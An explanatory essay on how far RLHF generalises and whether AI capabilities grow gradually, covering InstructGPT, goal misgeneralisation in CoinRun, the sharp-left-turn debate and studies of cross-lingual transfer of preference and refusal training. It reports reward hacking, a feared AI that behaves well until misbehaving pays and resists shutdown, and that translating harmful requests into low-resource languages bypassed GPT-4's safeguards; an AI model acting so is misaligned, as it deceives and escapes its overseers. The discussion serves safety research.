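# How far RLHF generalises, and whether AI capabilities emerge gradually

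## RLHF, scaling and what was expected of each

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Before RLHF, the model goes through pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of writing. That alone does not make it a good assistant, because a question on a web page is often followed by another question instead of an answer. In RLHF, people compare a limited number of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model predicts people would prefer. The method became a standard part of building chat assistants after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

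People who follow the field often make two claims together. One is that RLHF generalises better than expected, so the trained model mostly behaves as its developers intended even on inputs for which nobody judged its responses. The other is that capabilities, or what a model can do, grow continuously as models get larger, even where they seem to appear suddenly. Both claims compare an outcome with an expectation, so assessing them requires knowing what RLHF does, how far its training signal reaches, and who expected what.

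### The three steps

The usual reference for RLHF is OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to a set of prompts, called demonstrations, and the developers train the pre-trained model to reproduce them. Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. The developers use these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). In the last step, the language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People don't judge answers in this step, though developers can collect new comparisons and repeat the process.

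The reward model learns by minimising a loss over pairs of answers:

loss = −log sigmoid( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected) )

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here it turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. The negative logarithm is small when the reward model gave the person's choice a high probability and large when it did not.

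Suppose the prompt is to explain the moon's phases to a six-year-old. Answer A uses a lamp and a ball, while answer B is correct but uses orbital geometry. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 becomes a probability of 0.69 that a person prefers A. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and the correction is more than twice as strong. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss, and a reward of 1.2 has no meaning by itself.

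The reinforcement learning step then looks for a model that makes this quantity as large as possible, on average over prompts:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. The number β sets how heavily this movement is penalised. If β is 0.1 and training has already made answer A 20 times likelier, the logarithm is about 3, so A's score is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Another answer, C, opens by flattering the child's parent, and the reward model overrates it at 1.5. But C has become 5,000 times likelier, so its penalty is about 0.85, its score falls to 0.65, and training moves the model back towards A. The penalty is needed because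 the reward model only approximates human taste, and unrestricted training would lead to reward hacking, in which answers like C get a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

This objective has an exact solution in theory, in which each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, so in the ideal case RLHF only reweights answers the starting model could already produce. When the trained model behaves well on inputs nobody judged, much of that behaviour may come from pre-training.

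### What lies beyond the training signal

RLHF relies on generalisation in two places, since the reward model has to score answers that no person compared and the language model has to answer prompts it never practised on. Both happen constantly in everyday use, and neither is remarkable as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, made this distinction in December 2022 in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wrote that when developers pick at random which answers people compare, the reward model fills in the rest from the same distribution, which is the kind of generalisation machine learning is good at.

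A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and the inputs it receives in use, and inputs of the new kind are called out of distribution. A good result on one shift may not hold for another. A new prompt from the same sort of customer is barely a shift, while a prompt in another language is a larger one if training was almost wholly in English. The people judging the answers can also change. A reward model learns the preferences of particular contractors, and other people may choose differently. Tasks can become harder, even to the point where the people comparing answers cannot tell which one is right. The setting can move from conversation to tool use, where a model runs commands or sends emails and its mistakes have effects outside the chat window. The largest shift is probably to a new kind of behaviour, for example when a developer trains a model to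 give helpful, accurate answers and hopes that it will also not sabotage a task when it has the chance.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 interview with Filan, Leike gave mixed examples of how RLHF generalises. Instruction following had carried over to other languages, but refusals had carried over much less well. ChatGPT would refuse to help with a crime, then help when the user framed the request as role-play. He said he did not know the reason for the difference, and he doubted that anyone did.

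### Who expected what

At first, many researchers doubted that RLHF would work. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped start the work at OpenAI, recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. Leike remembered thinking it "reasonably likely that it wouldn't really work" when he began with simple agents playing Atari games. With InstructGPT, fine-tuning on human feedback raised people's preference for the model's answers as much as making the model more than a hundred times larger would have. Leike wrote that a factor of five would have amazed him. These expectations were recalled later, not recorded beforehand, and they concern how strongly RLHF worked on ordinary customer prompts rather than how far it generalises.

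Leike and Christiano were both cautious about how far RLHF would reach. Leike called generalisation so far impressive but advised against relying on it, because a developer who stops evaluating what a system does is "flying blind". His optimism came instead from thinking that evaluating work is easier than producing it, that researchers could improve their methods step by step, and that they only needed to align a system good enough to help with further alignment research. In 2023 he told Filan that RLHF in its current form would not scale, since it depends on people understanding in detail what the system is doing. Christiano listed two difficulties he had expected since 2015: the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate, and a system might behave well until it can gain by misbehaving, then do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. He also thought people overrated RLHF relative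 to other training methods, and guessed that ChatGPT would have had much the same impact with supervised training on good dialogues instead.

So the developers of RLHF expected it to be a useful first step that would stop working once tasks became too hard for humans to judge. However, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes it as good news that alignment has kept improving even though systems have arguably passed the level at which reliable human supervision could secure safety. The essay connects this with the lack of very significant scheming or collusion among models, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. This judgement dates from March 2026 and holds only as long as the monitors stay trustworthy.

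### The coin and the wall

Others expected worse, and could point to an experiment in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left edge of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

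The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but it pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the wall. The reward was correct throughout training, since the agent earned it only for reaching the coin. But "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned exactly the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training distinguished the two goals.

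This is hard to measure, because an agent running through a level will often touch a coin that happens to lie on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels picked up the displaced coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent picked it up in 55.50%. The paper plausibly attributes the small difference to the trained agent's skill at staying alive and not getting stuck. Tests of language models have the same problem, since a good answer on a new input can come from the intended rule or from another rule that gives the same answer on that input.

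Langosco and colleagues found that the error became rarer as they varied the training levels more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which surprisingly little variation was enough. Agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find it anywhere in the level. RLHF data are far more varied than the original CoinRun levels, which may be one reason preference training has generalised as well as it has, though a video-game agent trained from scratch is very different from a language model trained on much of the internet.

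### The sharp left turn and the reply to it

The best-known forecast of failure is *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. Soares argues that capabilities generalise better than alignment. He expects that an AI system will eventually become good enough at fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, to threaten the whole world. He calls this the sharp left turn, and predicts that the system's alignment will at the same time prove shallow and fail to generalise.

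His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it produced hunger and sexual desire in them rather than the aim of spreading genes. When humans became intelligent enough to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their purpose, and instead invented condoms. Once their abilities had increased sharply, the drives that had led them to spread their genes no longer reliably did so.

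The analogy rests on an argument about why the two should differ. Soares says that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, because those lessons share a simple logical structure. Learning systems are therefore drawn towards similar capabilities from many starting points. What a system uses its thinking for can vary freely, and nothing comparable draws it towards human purposes. Soares adds that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, so growing competence works against whatever training had made it accept shutdown. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* makes a related argument from the bias of neural networks towards simple solutions, which it says helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps "acting aligned". The problem it describes is not that the system misunderstands what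 its supervisors want.

Soares says in advance that some evidence would not change his mind. He considers language models' good answers to moral questions "not much evidence either way", and he expects scores on alignment measures to rise before the turn. He admits it is inconvenient that people who doubt his view may remain unconvinced until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he cannot say which thresholds. Good behaviour by present-day models is therefore weak evidence against his theory, though it still counts against anyone who expected alignment training to fail early.

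In the comments, one reader asked him why the ability to think accurately about science should emerge together with the coherent pursuit of goals, when the two might have quite different structures and emerge at very different times. Another pointed out that evolution selects behaviour directly, while an AI that plans with a model of the world can learn what to value separately from how the world works. This commenter thought the difference should help alignment generalise, but not nearly enough to solve the problem.

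Beren Millidge argued the reverse of Soares's thesis in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He started from a technical paper's offhand conjecture that a reward model usually generalises better than the model it trains. He says judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they like, even in new situations, long before they can arrange to get it. A system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and usually come to little harm, but it has no such easy default when it is unsure how to act. He adds that people write about their values so much that a language model comes to understand them largely as a by-product of pre-training.

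Millidge also cites the small size of reward models, often a single layer on top of a language model, as a sign that judging is easy. But that layer reads the internal states of the whole model beneath it, so its size is weak evidence of how much the judgement requires. His point about pre-training is stronger, and it fits the mathematics of the KL penalty, under which RLHF draws on what the starting model can already do. He grants that a capable model trained directly against a weaker reward model, without such a penalty, may find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. He also says he does not fully understand how training turns a description of values into motives.

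That last admission is central to the disagreement. Millidge argues mostly that AI systems will understand human values, while Soares expects them to understand those values but not care about them. If a developer keeps evaluating and correcting a system, understanding may be enough, because a model that understands human values can judge the system's behaviour and supply the corrections. If the system acts by itself for long stretches and learns as it goes, the question of what motivates it has to be settled beforehand. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, attributes part of the disagreement to this assumption about autonomy and supervision, and is mostly pessimistic.

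### Scaling laws and three senses of "gradual"

The second claim, about the growth of capabilities, starts from a regularity. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, its data or its training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training). For pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token, a common form is

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

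where C is compute and the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes. With b at 0.05, ten times the compute takes about 11% off the part of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase takes off another 11% of what is left. Researchers fit such curves on small models and use them to forecast the loss of large ones. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, though. It can fall smoothly while one particular skill, say three-digit multiplication, stays near zero and then rises steeply, and in 2022 researchers gave the name "emergent" to abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

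Whether growth is gradual depends on what one plots it against. Growth is gradual in scale if performance changes smoothly from smaller to larger models trained in a similar way, gradual in training if it changes smoothly within a single run as the model sees more data, and gradual in time if each leading model improves modestly on the one before it. Growth can be gradual in one of these senses and abrupt in another. If a skill climbs from 10% to 90% accuracy as compute grows a hundredfold, it can show a gentle slope when plotted against the logarithm of compute. But if a company's next model uses a hundred times the compute of its last one, its customers see the whole improvement at once. Conversely, a skill might appear suddenly at one point in a training run while the public, which sees only finished models, notices steady progress from year to year.

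Soares's evolution example shows that whether change looks gradual depends heavily on which quantity is plotted. He notes that natural selection worked continuously, yet produced a species whose machines sharply bent the curves for how fast and how high animals travel. That change was abrupt on the timescale that mattered to other species.

### Why people argue the two questions together

Developers improve alignment training by releasing a model, finding out where it misbehaves and changing the training. If capabilities grow gradually, each new model differs only somewhat from one that people already know, and an alignment failure has a fair chance of showing up while it is small enough to repair. After a sudden leap, developers would be releasing a model with abilities that alignment training had never been tested against. OpenAI took the same view in a planning document that Filan quoted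 to Leike: "we think a slower takeoff is easier to make safe". The sharp left turn is such a bleak prospect because it combines a sudden leap in capabilities with alignment that does not keep up.

Knowing how far RLHF generalises would not settle whether capabilities emerge gradually, or vice versa. If alignment generalised perfectly, a sudden leap in capabilities would be much less alarming. Gradual progress helps only if people can see failures when they happen, and it would do little against the danger Christiano described, a system that behaves well only as long as good behaviour serves it. Finding that models are better aligned than expected does not rule out that danger. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he had anticipated, but still puts the lower end of his range for existential risk from AI at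 5%. Leike told the same outlet that the hard part begins with models that are really superhuman.

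## InstructGPT and instructions in other languages

The best-known early evidence that RLHF generalises to inputs nobody judged comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to supply the human judgements. A screening test first checked whether applicants noticed sensitive content and how often their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own. Most of the contractors spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia.

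Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, and the labellers wrote some. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model about 33,000, and the reinforcement learning step about 31,000. For each reward-model prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs to learn from. Nearly half the prompts asked for a piece of writing, and most of the rest were questions, requests for ideas, chat or rewriting.

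Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time (±3 points), and still 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to imitate. RLHF clearly made the model more useful for what OpenAI's customers were asking. But the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, so these results provide little evidence about how far the training generalises.

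### New customers and new labellers

The preference results include a small shift between training and test data, because Ouyang and colleagues split the data by customer, and no customer whose prompts appeared in the test had contributed to training. But the test customers had written their prompts for an InstructGPT model, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

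The researchers also hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. They also split the original labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had been trained on. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward models had little room to improve.

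This is good evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of particular labellers. But the second group came from the same two companies and worked on the same kind of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and said more work was needed on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about what the model should do.

### Code and French

The more striking examples involve code and languages other than English. In one, the user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. In another, the user asked what a list does in a short program. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct.

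These were qualitative probes, with no count of successes and failures. The researchers picked prompts that illustrated the behaviour but did not pick among the outputs. GPT-3 answered the question about the program roughly half the time, so comparing one output from each model overstates the difference. The researchers claim only that InstructGPT "sometimes" follows instructions in other languages, and they note that it often replies in English.

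According to the appendix, an automatic classifier labelled about 96% of some 110,000 datapoints as English, but the researchers thought the true figure might be 99% or more because the classifier made mistakes. That leaves about 4,400 datapoints in other languages, or perhaps 1,100 or fewer, spread over at least 20 languages, including French. Labellers were generally supposed to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, but they sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions. InstructGPT was therefore trained on some examples in other languages, and without a comparison model trained only on English, nobody can tell how much those examples contributed to its ability to follow instructions in those languages.

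The same model failed on some unfamiliar prompts in plain English. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories about the benefits. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that few training prompts contained a false premise, and that the model generalised poorly to prompts with one. A French request for a story calls for much more familiar behaviour than the question about socks, though it may look further from the training data.

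### Leike's question

Leike, who co-led the project, later wrote on Twitter that the models had learned to follow instructions in other languages after training almost exclusively in English, and that "we still don't know why". He wished someone would figure it out. Some people who replied did not think this needed explaining.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is why a language model can use French at all. It can because its pre-training data included plenty of French. RLHF, if anything, made InstructGPT slightly worse at French. Its score on a French-to-English translation test fell, and mixing pre-training text back into the training recovered only part of the loss. The second question is why the model began to carry out French requests instead of continuing them, as GPT-3 usually did. That is a change in behaviour, and the training had rewarded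 it almost entirely in English.

One reply was that "follow instructions" is the natural goal to learn from InstructGPT's training, and that it should carry over to other languages much as someone who learns to drive in a red car can drive a blue one. In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the wall fitted the training equally well, but the person who made this argument found it hard to think of a second goal that fitted InstructGPT's. They admitted that this might be hindsight, and that a failure to generalise might have seemed just as natural.

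However, "do what the user asks, in English" is also a plausible goal, and it would have earned nearly the same reward on the InstructGPT data as "do what the user asks". The model often followed instructions in other languages but replied in English, so it generalised in the natural way on the task but not reliably on the language of the reply.

The other main reply was that if pre-training gives a model representations of meaning that are largely independent of language, RLHF may change how the model acts on them without changing the parts that translate into and out of each language. Researchers had already translated between languages by aligning representations learned separately from each, with no translated examples, which suggests that the representations have much the same structure. A sceptic asked whether anyone had established that RLHF mostly changes the abstract parts of the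 model. Another commenter pointed out that people can expect a result without understanding it, as they expected lightning to start fires long before they knew how it did so.

This second reply has the advantage of being testable. If shared representations are the reason, training in one language should carry over well to languages the model represents similarly, and badly to those it has barely learned.

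### Reward models in a second language

Researchers have since tested the reward model and the language model separately. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on judgements in one language and used it to improve answers in another. They tested summaries in six languages and open-ended dialogue in three. They either trained the language model against the reward model or generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score. In the best case, human judges preferred the result to the supervised starting model more than 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement.

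Surprisingly, a reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that using another language's reward model limits reward hacking. If a Spanish reward model overrates certain Spanish words, a model writing Spanish can learn to use them, but a model writing Russian hardly ever will. They found some support for this explanation, because word counts alone predicted reward scores slightly better when a reward model judged its own language (an R² of 0.65 against 0.63). Applying the original reward model directly did a little better than translating its training data and fitting a new one, with average win rates of 58.8% and 57.5%.

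In most of these tests, the language model had already had supervised fine-tuning in the target language. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuning data with machine translations, quality dropped considerably, partly because the translated texts differed in style. People's preferences therefore carried over well, but to a model that could already do the task in the target language.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared English reward models with ones trained in Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese, using 86,000 preference examples and two base models of 3 billion parameters. On a translated benchmark, the English reward models chose the better answer more often in all four languages, by an average of 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. Some of this lead may reflect data quality, since the English data were originals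 and the other sets were machine translations of them.

The averages also obscure an important failure on Chinese chat. In Chinese, the English reward models did much better on reasoning, by 26.7 points with one base model and 16.9 with the other, but worse on ordinary chat, by 14.0 and 11.1 points. One of them picked the better Chinese chat answer only 54.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Judging conversation probably depends more on the language itself than judging code or mathematics does.

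Hong and colleagues think training on English works well because it changes the base model least. They ran the same passages in five languages through each reward model and measured how far the internal states had collapsed towards a single direction. Training on English kept the model closest to the original, and training on Korean caused the most collapse.

### English-only preference training

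A stricter version of the InstructGPT experiment needs a model trained in many languages and preference data in only one. Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, started from Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model with pre-training and supervised fine-tuning in 23 languages but no preference training. The model could therefore already use each language, and they tested whether better behaviour would spread between them. They trained it on 50,000 English prompts, then on 50,000 prompts divided equally among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese.

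They also compared two methods. The online method, RLOO, scores new answers throughout training, as ordinary RLHF does. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer in each more likely relative to the rejected one. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives the trained model's win percentage minus its loss percentage.

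| Preference data | Method | English | Languages absent from preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | Online | +9.0 | +7.3 |
| English only | DPO | +18.5 | +2.0 |
| Five languages | Online | +25.0 | +19.4 |
| Five languages | DPO | +22.0 | +3.8 |

With the online method, roughly four fifths of the English gain carried over to languages without any preference data, whereas most of the gain from DPO did not. These proportions are rough because the English figures come from only 200 prompts, but the difference between the methods is large. This difference suggests that transfer depends on how developers use the preferences as well as on what the model learned in pre-training.

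Adding four more languages also more than doubled the online method's gain in the languages left out, without increasing the total number of prompts. This resembles the effect of varying the coin's position in CoinRun. Training on the same preferences in several languages probably makes it harder for a model to learn a rule that applies only in English.

### A mechanism, at least for toxic text

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) offers the most direct evidence about what happens inside a model. The researchers applied DPO to several multilingual models using 24,576 English prompts, each with one toxic and one harmless continuation. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages that were likely to draw out toxic text, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. For mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at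 least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For the larger Llama 3, the drop was proportionally smaller, from 64.2% to 20.1%, possibly because the researchers adjusted less than 2% of its parameters.

To find out why, they trained a simple classifier on toxic English comments and used it to search mGPT for neurons that promote toxic words. Of the model's 196,608 neurons, they found 36 that were both linked to toxic content and active when the model produced it. These neurons promoted related words in several languages at once, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them. After DPO on English alone, the neurons' activity fell in all 17 languages.

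Li and colleagues then turned down those 36 neurons in the untrained model, which cut average toxicity across the languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on their toxicity detector's scale. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the supposed cause and saw the effect change. It fits well with the second reply to Leike, that English training dampened something the languages share.

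They could also predict how well the training would carry over to each language by measuring how reliably the model's internal states could be used to match a sentence with its English translation. Toxicity fell more in languages where the matching was more reliable, with a correlation of 0.73. It fell most in Romance and Germanic languages and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's pre-training.

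However, avoiding toxic words is a much simpler behaviour than following instructions, and the search for neurons covered only one small model. The training also made the text somewhat less fluent. The answer to Leike's question is therefore well supported for avoiding toxic words and plausible for following instructions, which is the behaviour he asked about.

### Refusals in less-resourced languages

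Refusal of harmful requests has carried over less well to other languages, as Leike observed in 2023. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) translated harmful requests and gave them to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The resource class in the table, from 0 to 5, reflects how much data and software exist for a language.

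| Language | Native speakers | Resource class | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 380 million | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 47 million | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 1 | 92.0% |

The number of speakers matters much less than the amount of data. Yoruba has nine times as many speakers as Belarusian, but the model refused far less often in Yoruba. Ivanova also found that the model's internal states separated harmful from harmless requests most clearly in English, less clearly in Belarusian, and poorly in the other three languages. Training a model to refuse harmful requests cannot help much if it does not distinguish them from harmless ones.

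Ivanova counts every answer that is not a refusal as compliance, so a confused or useless reply in Tajik raises these percentages as much as a dangerous one. Still, they are consistent with *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety training in English does not transfer reliably. The causes it lists include uneven pre-training and a shortage of preference data from native speakers. In one early study it cites, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, against less than 15% for high-resource languages. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier work reporting that RLHF reduces harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

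The studies differ in their languages as well as in the behaviour they test, so they don't establish that helpfulness generalises and refusal does not. Dang and colleagues tested 23 languages that Aya's developers had trained it to use, and the 17 in the toxicity study all had at least a moderate amount of data. Neither study tested Tajik or Bashkir. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite evidence that models follow ordinary instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources, so part of the gap between helpfulness and refusal must come from the choice of languages.

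Probably not everything RLHF teaches a model carries over to other languages, since Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusals transferred poorly even to Chinese. Refusing is also harder than following instructions in one respect, because the model has to detect the harm and then override its tendency to do what the user asks. If instruction following carries over to a language but harm detection does not, the model can carry out dangerous requests in that language without detecting that they are harmful.

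People also express harmful intentions differently in different cultures, which translated tests can miss. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) pairs literal translations of harmful prompts with culturally local versions in four African languages, and reports that the transfer of safety behaviour breaks down on the local versions. It criticises the studies by Dang and Hong and their colleagues for relying on literal translation and on better-resourced languages. The criticism applies particularly to Dang and colleagues' main test set, whose creators deliberately avoided instructions that refer to a specific culture or place.

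## RLHF against supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs

InstructGPT went through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so its good answers to unfamiliar prompts could have come from either step, or from pre-training. To separate these effects, researchers need to stop some models after supervised fine-tuning, continue others with RLHF, and test both on inputs unlike the training data. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made this comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), using LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They pointed out that almost all earlier work on RLHF had tested models on the kind of inputs used in training.

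### From Reddit posts to news articles

The researchers tested an SFT model, an RLHF model and best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Best-of-16 sampling uses the same reward model as RLHF but no reinforcement learning.

The first task was summarising. The training data were about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, plus about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. The researchers tested the models on other Reddit posts and then on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For the second task, following instructions, they used models that another project, AlpacaFarm, had trained from LLaMA 7B. They tested these on new instructions of the kind used in training, on AlpacaEval (a mixture of instructions from several public datasets), and on requests with several linked steps. One such request was to sort five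 emotions into two categories and explain why each belonged there.

GPT-4 compared each of the model's answers with a reference answer, and the win rate is how often it preferred the model's. The generalisation gap is the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on unfamiliar ones. The two measures can rank models differently. If one model wins 50% of comparisons on familiar inputs and 35% on unfamiliar ones, while another wins 40% and 30%, the first has the higher win rate on both but the second has the smaller gap.

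| Unfamiliar test | Win rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, best first | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Multi-step instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF therefore beat SFT on every test. But it also beat SFT on familiar inputs, so in two of the three cases its lead on unfamiliar inputs may only mean that it was already the better model. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5% higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions, a small advantage that the generalisation gap did not show. Kirk and colleagues conclude that RLHF generalised better on the hardest instructions and about as well as SFT, or slightly worse, on easier shifts.

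"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" suggests that RLHF's advantage may grow with the size of the shift, which would help explain why it works so well in products that receive varied requests. The evidence for this is weak. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles is also a large shift, but RLHF's win rate fell about as much as SFT's. The suggestion rests mainly on the multi-step instructions, which GPT-4 judged. RLHF models tend to write longer answers, and GPT-4 may have preferred longer answers when a request had several parts.

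The researchers checked GPT-4 against existing sets of human comparisons. Its choices matched people's 71.7% of the time for Reddit posts and 65.5% for news, about as often as people agreed with one another. Two people also judged the summaries of 25 inputs from each summarisation test set. On news articles, GPT-4 rated the RLHF summary above the reference 24% of the time (six articles) and the SFT summary above it 8% of the time (two articles). The human judges preferred each to the reference 30% of the time. This sample is far too small to overturn the main result, but it shows no sign that people preferred RLHF on news.

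A second set of experiments used five models from OPT, an older Meta family, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers split the Reddit data by length, sentiment and forum, so that a model might train on short posts and be tested on long ones. At the largest size, best-of-n sampling did best and SFT worst on all three splits, and RLHF's generalisation gap shrank as the models grew. However, another reward model trained on the same preference data scored the outputs, which probably favoured RLHF and best-of-n sampling because both had also used a reward model.

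### The loss of variety

RLHF also made the model's answers to a given input much more alike. Kirk and colleagues measured this by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and calculating three scores for variety. The first is the number of distinct sequences of one to five tokens, corrected for length. The second is one minus the average similarity between the summaries, after a language model has turned each into a vector. The third is based on a model that detects whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and is higher when there are more contradictions.

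RLHF reduced LLaMA's first two scores substantially and left the third about the same. The largest of the five OPT models lost even more variety, and after RLHF it wrote almost the same summary each time. Its score for distinct sequences fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF, and its score for differences in content fell from 0.45 to 0.06.

A model could do this and still write very different summaries of different posts, so the researchers also compared summaries across many posts, taking one from each. RLHF reduced variety here too, but only slightly. They interpret this as evidence of mode collapse, a tendency to write in one style whatever the input. Judging by the OPT results, this seems to be a weakness of smaller models. At 125 million parameters, the score for distinct sequences was 0.69 after RLHF and 0.86 after SFT, but at 6.7 billion parameters both scores were 0.87.

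Some loss of variety follows from the mathematics of RLHF. In the exact solution, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward score, and Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05. The two explanations of the moon's phases scored 1.2 and 0.4, and this gap of 0.8 makes the higher-scoring one e^16, or about 9 million, times more likely relative to the other than it was before training. An ideal RLHF model with this setting would give its highest-scoring answer nearly every time.

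The researchers tried values of β from 0.01 to 1 and found that a heavier penalty produced less varied answers to each post and generally worse summaries. By the same formula, a larger β should preserve more variety, and they do not have an explanation for the discrepancy. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether one measures the model's next-token predictions or its finished answers.

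Whether the loss of variety matters depends on the use. Someone who wants one good summary loses little, but a novelist who asks for twenty plots may get the same one twenty times. Kirk and colleagues summed up the choice between RLHF and SFT as "It depends!" in the slides for their conference talk.

### Why judging may carry over better than imitating

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model one good answer to each prompt and makes that answer more likely, token by token. It also makes equally good answers with different wording less likely. RLHF trains the model on its own answers, so the model gets feedback on its mistakes and is rewarded for good answers that no demonstrator wrote.

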